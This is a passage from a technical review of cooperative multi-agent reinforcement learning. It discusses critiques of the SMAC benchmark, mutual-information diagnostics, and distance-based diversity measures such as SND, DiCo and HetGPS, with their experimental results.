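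Wang and colleagues explain MAVEN's weak results by arguing that StarCraft battles start as soon as the units appear, so exploration matters little. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (Leroy, Pisane and Ernst, 2022) tests this explanation, though it had a different aim. It modified the benchmark so that two learning teams could fight each other. A team facing a scripted opponent can wait for the enemy to arrive, but two untrained teams first have to learn to cross the map and find each other.

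They trained 210 teams on each of two maps, with ten runs for each combination of method and type of opponent. They then rated the teams by Elo, a score used to predict who will win a match. MAVEN still didn't do best. On `3m`, QMIX had the highest ratings, and MAVEN's weakest teams were rated below those of QMIX and QVMix. On `3s5z`, QVMix had the highest ratings and MAVEN the lowest.

This is evidence against the explanation, but not strong evidence. Finding an enemy on a small, open map is a mild exploration problem compared with the long path in the four-room maze. All the methods also decayed $\epsilon$ over 2 million steps, four times longer than usual, which gave QMIX more time to explore at random. MAVEN's results on `3s5z` when it trained against a population of teams were also inconsistent with the other experiments, and the study could not identify why.

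Hu and colleagues' tuning results show that the explanation can't hold for every StarCraft map. Slower $\epsilon$ decay raised QMIX's win rate by 23% on `3s5z_vs_3s6z` and by 38% on `6h_vs_8z`, which complicates MAVEN's lead on the second map. But on `corridor`, the other map where MAVEN clearly beat QMIX in its inventors' tests, tuned QMIX won every game with $\epsilon$ decaying over only 100,000 steps. The biggest improvement there came from switching the optimiser to Adam, so QMIX's failure on that map had much to do with optimisation.

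### Battles that a fixed script can win

The benchmark itself is also open to question. If a battle always starts the same way and has little randomness, a team can win by replaying a fixed sequence of actions. *SMACv2* tests how far this is true of the original maps by training MAPPO and QMIX agents that see only their own index and the time step. The learning algorithm could still use the full state during training.

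Blind MAPPO agents won as often as agents with normal observations on `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z` and `bane_vs_bane`. They did worse on `8m_vs_9m` and `27m_vs_30m` but still won often. Blind QMIX agents did well on `2c_vs_64zg` and `MMM2`. Blind agents failed with both algorithms only on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` and `5m_vs_6m`.

In a second experiment, a network trained to predict QMIX's team value from the time step alone had an error of 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode.

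This matters most for claims about adaptation. Blind agents learned to win on five of the six standard maps Wang and colleagues used to test ROMA. Those five include `MMM2` and `10m_vs_11m`, where most of the paper's pictures of roles changing during battle come from. ROMA's agents may still have adapted usefully, but a high win rate on those maps doesn't show that they needed to.

The finding also suggests that the original maps favour methods that reward agents for being identifiable. A script needs each agent index to have its own fixed behaviour, and EOI and CDS encourage that link between index and behaviour. SMACv2 weakens the link by randomising battles. In an optional setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it reliably, which gives agents a reason to share what they know.

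This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the largest reported gains for MAVEN, CDS, CIA and ACORM, because they include maps on which the blind agents failed. Yet on three of those four maps, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, Hu and colleagues' tuning raised QMIX's win rate from 3% or less to 93% or more. Blind agents' failure on a map also doesn't prove that winning there requires observation, because a nearly deterministic battle may have a winning script that training didn't find.

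### What other benchmarks demand

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of audit to 37 scenarios from the particle environments, SMAX, the cooking game Overcooked, Hanabi, and MaBrax, where agents share control of a simulated robot. The study used MAPPO and a version of it with no shared information during training, each with and without memory. It ran every setting with ten seeds and tuned the algorithms separately for each scenario, with up to twelve settings per algorithm on the particle and original SMAX maps.

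The study used mutual information to diagnose the behaviour of trained agents, not to reward it. In the table, $o$ is an agent's current observation, $h$ is its memory and $\tau$ is its trajectory up to the previous step. The diagnostic for each question counts as positive if it exceeds its average value when each agent's actions are randomly shuffled in time.

| Question | Measure | Scenarios where the answer was yes |
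|---|---|---|
| Does memory help? | A significantly higher return with memory, and $I(h_i; a_i \mid o_i)$ above the baseline | 16 of 37 |
| Does a teammate's information help predict an agent's action? | $I(\tau_i, o_i; a_j \mid \tau_j, o_j)$ | 26 of 37 |
| Do agents coordinate on the same step? | $I(a_i; a_j \mid o_i, o_j)$ | 24 of 37 |
| Does one agent's past predict another's next action? | $I(\tau_i; a_j \mid \tau_j)$, averaged over the episode | 30 of 37 |

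The memory result is the most solid because it is based on returns. All the trained agents' actions depended on their past to some degree, but in 21 of the 37 scenarios this did not significantly raise returns. Memory helped in all three particle tasks, all twelve SMAX maps and one of the 22 other scenarios.

The SMAX and SMACv2 results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments use different simulators and test different things. A recurrent network can also count steps, which a network without memory can't do, so some of the gain from memory could come from following a fixed sequence of actions.

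The teammate-information measure has the same fault as ROMA's identifiability objective. Under decentralised execution, an agent chooses its action from its own history alone. Once that history is known, nothing about a teammate can improve the prediction, so the true value is zero for every trained team:

$$p(a_j \mid \tau_i, o_i, \tau_j, o_j) = p(a_j \mid \tau_j, o_j) \quad \Rightarrow \quad I(\tau_i, o_i; a_j \mid \tau_j, o_j) = 0.$$

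The positive results must come from the estimation. Tessera and colleagues use nearest-neighbour estimators, which they acknowledge are biased when histories are long. If the estimator doesn't fully account for agent $j$'s own history, a teammate's similar history will seem to add information. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct this, because it also destroys the link between an agent's action and its own observations.

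They consider the measure validated because it was positive in one of five layouts of the original Overcooked, where agents see everything, and in nine of eleven layouts of a version that hides information. The measure evidently responds to hidden information, but we can't conclude from it that teammates' private knowledge reaches an agent's decisions.

The measure of one agent's past influence doesn't have this fault, because it leaves out agent $j$'s newest observation, through which $j$ can learn what agent $i$ has just done. The measure was higher in the particle task where a speaker has to tell a listener where to go than in the other two particle tasks, as it should be.

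Teams showed same-step coordination on four of the nine SMAX maps modelled on the original benchmark and on none of the three modelled on SMACv2. VM3-AC is designed to increase this kind of dependence, but the result suggests that teams trained on such maps can do without it. However, the diagnostics measure only what these algorithms learned, and a stronger algorithm might coordinate differently in the same battle.

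### EOI and CDS on tasks without opponents

In StarCraft and football, a team plays against scripted opponents. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested eleven methods, including EOI built on MAA2C (an actor-critic method) and CDS built on QPLEX, on tasks with no opponent. In one task, agents must find food on a large grid and eat it at the same moment. In another, agents stand on pressure plates to open doors for each other. Other tasks involve warehouse robots, cooking, and games in which the agents see only images.

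Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many methods with leading results on StarCraft and football can do worse than standard baselines on these tasks. Yet many of the tasks have sparse rewards and require joint exploration, so they should suit methods that add an intrinsic reward. The finding covers the eleven methods as a group, so it is a reason for caution about EOI and CDS but doesn't rank them. The benchmark also reports training times, which papers on new methods often omit. Training time matters for CDS because it trains two prediction networks in addition to its agents.

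EOI had mixed results on StarCraft in the CIA experiments, and so did CDS on football in Yu and colleagues' tests. Both results are consistent with the warning.

### The cost of choosing a weight

Every method that adds an intrinsic reward needs a weight for it, and searching for that weight adds to the compute the method needs. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitive teams are to this choice. Its bonus rewards an agent for reaching states many steps away from those it has already visited. In a task where eight agents have to pass through a narrow corridor, MAPPO with this bonus explored well at a weight of 0.1 and did worse at 0.02 and at 1.

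Their own method, EFXPLORER, has no fixed weight. It updates each agent on whichever is smaller, the improvement in the task reward or the amount by which the bonus exceeds a target that rises during training. With five seeds, it outperformed COIN, a method that rewards social influence, on tasks from SMAX, the particle environments and a robot simulator. The weight experiment bears only indirectly on methods such as CDS, because its bonus isn't a mutual-information term. But CDS and CIA also needed separate weights for different StarCraft maps.

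## Distances between policies as an alternative to information (2021 to 2026)

Even with a well-chosen weight, identity rewards have a ceiling of $\log n$, which a team reaches as soon as every agent is recognisable. Since 2021, several groups have instead measured how far apart policies are.

### One cell apart or fifty

Suppose two agents move along a corridor of numbered cells, and agent 1 always stops on cell 0 while agent 2 always stops on cell $k$. The stopping cell identifies the agent whether $k$ is 1 or 50, so it gives 1 bit of information about the agent's identity in both cases.

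The Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, does differ between the two cases. Here all of agent 1's probability has to move $k$ cells, so the distance is 1 in the first case and 50 in the second. A reward for being identifiable gives agent 2 a reason to leave cell 0 but no reason to go beyond cell 1. If the stopping points are noisy, the information rises gradually as the agents move apart, then levels off once their ranges no longer overlap.

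Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Diversity-Enriched Regularizer for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study a single agent that switches between several subpolicies, which tend to become alike during training. They criticise mutual information as a diversity objective because the number of subpolicies caps it and because it gives no useful gradient once the distributions stop overlapping. Their regularizer instead pushes each subpolicy's action distribution away from its nearest neighbour. The number of subpolicies doesn't cap this distance, though the designer can still cap it through the choice of how to measure the cost of moving probability.

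Single-agent skill discovery provides evidence that a distance objective changes what agents learn. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) trains each skill to get as far as possible from its starting state. A network learns a potential, a score for each state that may change by at most 1 per step, so that differences in score reflect the number of steps between states. A skill's reward is the increase in its own potential, minus a penalty if the same move raises another skill's potential. Without the penalty, every skill could go the same way.

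Durugkar and colleagues compared this method, WIC, with VIC and its classifier-based reward. In an open 15 × 15 grid with four skills, VIC's skills stopped once their end points were distinct, while WIC's went as far as they could. In a map with four rooms, VIC sent its skills to the corners of the starting room, and WIC sent its skills deep into the two adjoining rooms. WIC scored higher than two information-based methods on three of six Atari games and about the same on the other three, so travelling further didn't always help with the task.

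### What a distance needs

An obvious drawback of distances is that, unlike information, they require a meaningful way to measure how far apart two behaviours are. Renumbering the corridor's cells at random leaves the information at 1 bit but makes the Wasserstein distance computed from the new numbers meaningless. Changing the units of an action from metres to centimetres multiplies the distance by 100 and leaves the information unchanged.

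Durugkar and colleagues measure distance by counting steps under the agent's current policy instead of using straight-line distance, because two points on either side of a wall may be close in coordinates but many steps apart. Their measure therefore depends on a policy that changes during training.

Distances between actions have a different weakness. They give full weight to differences that DIAYN penalises, such as gripping a cup more tightly without moving it. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its own measure has this limitation, since very different actions can have the same effect in a robot with more motors than it needs.

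### System Neural Diversity

*System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) introduced the most widely used distance for teams, SND, which takes four steps to compute.

1. Run the team for several episodes and collect every agent's observations in a set $O$.
2. Give each observation $o$ to the policies of agents $i$ and $j$, whichever agent it came from, and measure the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between the action distributions they output.
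3. Average over the observations to get the distance between the two agents:
$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o), \pi_j(o)\big).$$
4. Average over all pairs of agents:
$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

The subscript 2 means that the cost of moving probability is the squared distance, with a square root taken at the end. For Gaussian policies with means $\mu_i, \mu_j$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_i, \Sigma_j$, this has a closed form:

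$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_i + \Sigma_j - 2\big(\Sigma_j^{1/2} \Sigma_i \Sigma_j^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

If the action dimensions are independent, as in most continuous-control policies, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian policies simplifies to $W_2^2 = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \|\sigma_i - \sigma_j\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations. Computing it requires no classifier or critic, so it avoids the estimation gap of the information bounds.

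Bettini and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance to a KL divergence because the KL divergence depends heavily on how certain the policies are. For two Gaussian policies with means of 0.5 and −0.5 for one action, the KL divergence is 50 nats if both standard deviations are 0.1, and 5,000 nats if both are 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 1 in both cases. Policies usually become more certain as they learn, so a KL measure would rise sharply even if the agents' average actions stayed the same.

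Because SND averages over pairs of agents, adding agents doesn't raise it by itself. In a task where every agent heads for its own goal, SND was 1.51 with two agents and 1.43 with eight, while hierarchic social entropy, an older measure from robotics, rose from 1.51 to 5.21. When the agents shared two goals, SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight, because more of them were doing the same job.

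Because SND is an average, teams with different structures can also have the same score. If four agents form two pairs, with identical policies within each pair and a distance of 2 between the pairs, four of the six distances are 2 and the other two are 0, so SND is 1.33. Four agents that are all 1.33 apart have the same SND.

Step 2 has a less obvious problem. Once the agents in the four-room maze have specialised, agent 3 may never see the left-hand room, but SND still depends on whatever its network happens to output for observations from that room. Bettini and colleagues collect observations from real episodes to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but an observation familiar to one agent may be new to another. Conversely, a team that shares one network without agent indices always has an SND of zero, even if different observations lead its agents to behave quite differently.

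SND can detect learned differences between agents that don't affect their current reward. Bettini and colleagues trained two agents to fly north together, one of which could shield the other from wind. Wind blew during training iterations 100 to 400, stopped, and returned at iteration 600. Agents with separate networks learned the shielding formation and kept it after the wind stopped. They then earned the same reward as agents sharing a network, but their SND was higher than before the wind. When the wind returned, they earned the maximum reward immediately.

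SND compares every pair of agents, so its computation grows with the square of the team size. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) samples a random tenth of the pairs instead. With 500 agents, this cut the time for one measurement from 15.5 seconds to 1.6, and in a training run with 100 agents, the sampled value closely followed the full one. SND also requires all agents to have the same observation and action spaces, so it can't directly compare a drone with a wheeled robot.

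### Setting the amount of diversity

A measure in closed form makes it possible to fix the diversity of a team instead of rewarding it. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) do this in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a method called DiCo (diversity control). Like CDS, it gives each agent a shared part and an individual part. CDS restrains the individual part with an L1 penalty, which sets no particular level. DiCo rescales it:

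$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\, \pi_{h,i}(o).$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the output of the shared network, $\pi_{h,i}$ is agent $i$'s deviation from it, $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the chosen diversity and $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. The sum applies to the parameters of the action distribution, such as its mean.

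This works because the distance between two agents with the same standard deviation is the distance between their means, where the shared part cancels. Multiplying each agent's deviation from the shared part by a factor $\lambda$ therefore multiplies every distance, and so their average, by $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda = \mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}/\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ gives exactly the chosen diversity. In practice $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is a moving average over training batches, so the match is approximate.

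DiCo adds nothing to the reward, so the team can't give up task reward to gain intrinsic reward. But its constraint can exclude the best team if the chosen level of diversity is wrong. In a rowing task from Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, four agents, two on each side of a boat, have to turn it without knowing which side they are on. The best team has two identical pairs that take opposite actions, −1 and 1, which gives the SND of 1.33 calculated above. Teams held at 1.33 learned fastest and got the most reward, while teams held at 0.5 or 2 did worse. A shared network with agent indices also ended with a worse policy.

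In most tasks nobody can calculate the right level of diversity in advance. DiCo's other experiments compared teams at several levels with teams whose individual parts were unconstrained.

| Task | Unconstrained team | Team with a chosen diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents eat four pieces of food (4 seeds) | Two agents sometimes pursue the same piece | At SND 6, learns the best policy, and sooner |
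| Three agents sample an area (3 seeds) | Sometimes revisits cells that a teammate has sampled | At SND 5, each agent covers its own area and the reward is higher |
| Two agents chase a third (5 seeds) | Settles at SND 0.3, and both run straight at the target | At SND 0.6, nearly doubles the reward, with moves such as cutting off escape routes |

In the chasing task, holding the team's diversity at 0.3 gave the same reward as leaving it unconstrained. The gain therefore came from the extra diversity, not from DiCo's architecture. In a fourth task, where agents push a package together, training improved when diversity was held below the unconstrained team's level.

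*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) applied DiCo to simulated soccer against scripted opponents that grew stronger during training. In two-against-two games without kicking, an SND of 0.2 worked best, while 0.1 and 0.5 did worse. With five players a side, one agent became a goalkeeper, though all players were physically identical. The best diverse team won 50.6% of 10,000 matches against the best team with a shared policy. In the five-a-side game with kicking, unconstrained teams became extremely diverse and failed to learn the task, so too much diversity can be as harmful as too little. These experiments used three seeds.

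Useful values of $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ range from 0.2 to 6 depending on the task, so it needs tuning, much like an intrinsic reward's weight. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok name this as DiCo's main limitation and suggest setting a minimum or maximum instead of an exact value. A distance is harder to satisfy trivially than identity information, but a team can still meet the target without acting differently by choosing actions beyond the allowed range. DiCo needs an extra measure to discourage this.

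### When the task rewards diversity at all

Neither a distance nor an information term reveals whether a team needs to be diverse. Amir and colleagues, whose condition for when specialising pays appeared in the discussion of shared networks, define the heterogeneity gain as

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

$R_{\text{het}}$ is the highest reward when each agent can divide its effort among the tasks in any way, and $R_{\text{hom}}$ is the highest reward when all agents must divide their effort in the same way. An inner function $T$ turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score, and an outer function $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward.

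Whether the gain is positive depends on how the two functions treat inequality. A function is Schur-convex if it rises when the same total is concentrated in fewer entries, and Schur-concave if it rises when the total is spread more evenly. Amir and colleagues prove three results:

- If $T$ is strictly Schur-convex and $U$ rises strictly with every score, the gain is positive, unless every optimal identical plan puts all the agents on one task.
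- If $T$ is Schur-concave, the gain is zero.
- If the scores always add up to the same total and $U$ is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero.

Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks, and a task's score is the sum of the agents' squared efforts on it. If the reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores, the agents earn $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when they divide their effort identically and 2 when each puts all its effort into a different task, so the gain from specializing is 0.59. If the reward is the plain sum of the scores, specialists still earn 2, but so do two agents that put all their effort into the same task. The gain is then zero, which is the exception in the first result.

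Amir and colleagues tested the theory in two games by training teams with separate networks and teams with a shared one, and took the difference in reward as the gain. The first game has one step, no observations, four agents and four tasks. In the second, agents move towards goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close the agent is to it. They used nine seeds for each game.

| Outer and inner function | What earns the most | Predicted gain, one-step game | Measured gain, one-step game | Measured gain, moving to goals |
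|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of maximum | A specialist on every task | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mean of maximum | A specialist on every task | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Mean of mean | Any division of effort | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximum of minimum | All agents on one task | 0 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

The theory correctly predicted which rewards favour specialists, but not the size of the gain once agents had to move. The values in the last row are negative because separate networks learned uniform behaviour more slowly. In a one-step game with eight agents and eight tasks, where each agent could choose only one task, the resulting shortfall in reward reached 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. The predictions also held in a football drill where only part of the reward had the required form.

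Amir and colleagues then developed HetGPS, a search method that trains the two kinds of team side by side and adjusts the reward's parameters to widen the gap between them. Over 13 seeds, it made the inner function more convex and the outer one more concave, in line with the theory.

In the goal task, richer observations also removed the gain from separate networks. With the minimum of the maximum, agents that shared a network at first all went to the midpoint between two goals. Amir and colleagues then gave them a sensor that detects nearby teammates and raised its range from 0 to 0.35. As the range grew, the agents could choose different goals, and the gain shrank to nothing.

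A positive gain shows that specialists would get more reward, but training may not find them. In EOI's version of the maze, agents with separate networks still crowded into one room, although the best team spreads out. The theory also covers only the reward, and Amir and colleagues leave open how the environment's dynamics affect the need for specialists.

### Weights for an agent, or for a moment

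HyperMARL needs no diversity reward or target. It generates each agent's weights from its identity and keeps them for the whole episode. EOI, CDS and DiCo also tie behaviour to identity.

*Events as Triggers* argues that behaviour should instead change when the task does, for instance when a door opens or a teammate fails. It has three parts:

- **A shared policy with small adapters.** A hyper-network outputs a pair of small matrices for each agent, whose product modifies the last layer of the shared network.
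- **Updates at events.** The hyper-network runs at the start of an episode and again whenever an event occurs. Between events, each agent keeps its adapter.
- **A diversity target.** The adapters are rescaled as in DiCo, but the method measures distances between all the behaviours in a batch of parallel episodes, whichever agents perform them.

The last change matters because SND compares agents by index, and two agents that swap jobs halfway through an episode may look alike on average. The paper calls the new measure Neural Manifold Diversity.

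With five seeds, the event-based method completed at least 95% of episodes on four tasks: navigation, dispersion (reaching several targets from one starting point), pushing a package and football. In dispersion, DiCo completed about 80%, and HyperMARL and a fully shared network did poorly. In football, all the rival methods were near zero. Only the event-based method solved a task in which one agent must hold down a pressure plate to open a door, wait for a teammate to hold another plate on the far side, and then go through the door. Without updates at events, the last agent stayed behind the door.

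Some of these baselines performed much better in the papers that introduced them. HyperMARL matched separate networks on a similar dispersion task, and DiCo's soccer teams scored in nearly every match, though their agents could communicate and their opponents' strength increased gradually. The event-based hyper-network also requires a person to define the events in advance, and it needs every agent's observations whenever it runs. Its agents therefore have information that decentralised teams lack, which may explain part of its lead.

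The method completed about the same number of episodes across a hundredfold range of diversity targets, whereas DiCo's results depended heavily on the target. Removing the events, the diversity target or the adapters mainly made results vary more between seeds. The paper proves that the rescaling removes any part of the reward gradient that would change the team's diversity. It concludes that diversity and reward don't conflict, but the proof shows only that training keeps diversity at the chosen level. If the best team has a different level of diversity, training can't reach it.

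### Matching a requested behaviour

Information is still useful when the aim is a varied set of teams rather than varied agents within a team. Quality-diversity methods keep an archive divided into cells, each for a different style of behaviour, and store the best policy found for each cell. A behaviour descriptor, a short vector chosen by the designer, determines which cell a policy belongs to. For a two-legged robot, it might record how often each foot touches the ground.

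Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bring this idea to cooperative teams with a method called MIQD. An earlier single-agent method rewarded a policy according to the distance between the descriptor it achieved and the one requested. Chen and colleagues consider that reward too crude to show how each action contributes to a behaviour, and replace the distance with mutual information. In each round, MIQD draws a target descriptor $d^*$ and trains the team's value function on

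$$r(s, \mathbf{u}) + I(s, \mathbf{u}; d^*),$$

where $s$ is the state and $\mathbf{u}$ is the joint action.

MIQD has to divide this information into contributions from single steps. It computes descriptors over short windows of an episode, smooths them twice, and trains a MINE estimator to score how well states and actions match them. With a perfect estimator, a state and action score highly if they are more common in windows with the requested descriptor than in general. This resembles PMIC's reward for actions typical of good episodes, except that MIQD rewards behavior typical of a requested style.

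The ceiling on identity information doesn't apply here, because a descriptor can take many more values than there are agents. But the designer's choice of descriptor determines which differences count, much as the choice of metric does for a distance. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Chen and colleagues report that MIQD beat strong baselines on the best policy's reward, the share of cells filled, and the total reward across the archive.
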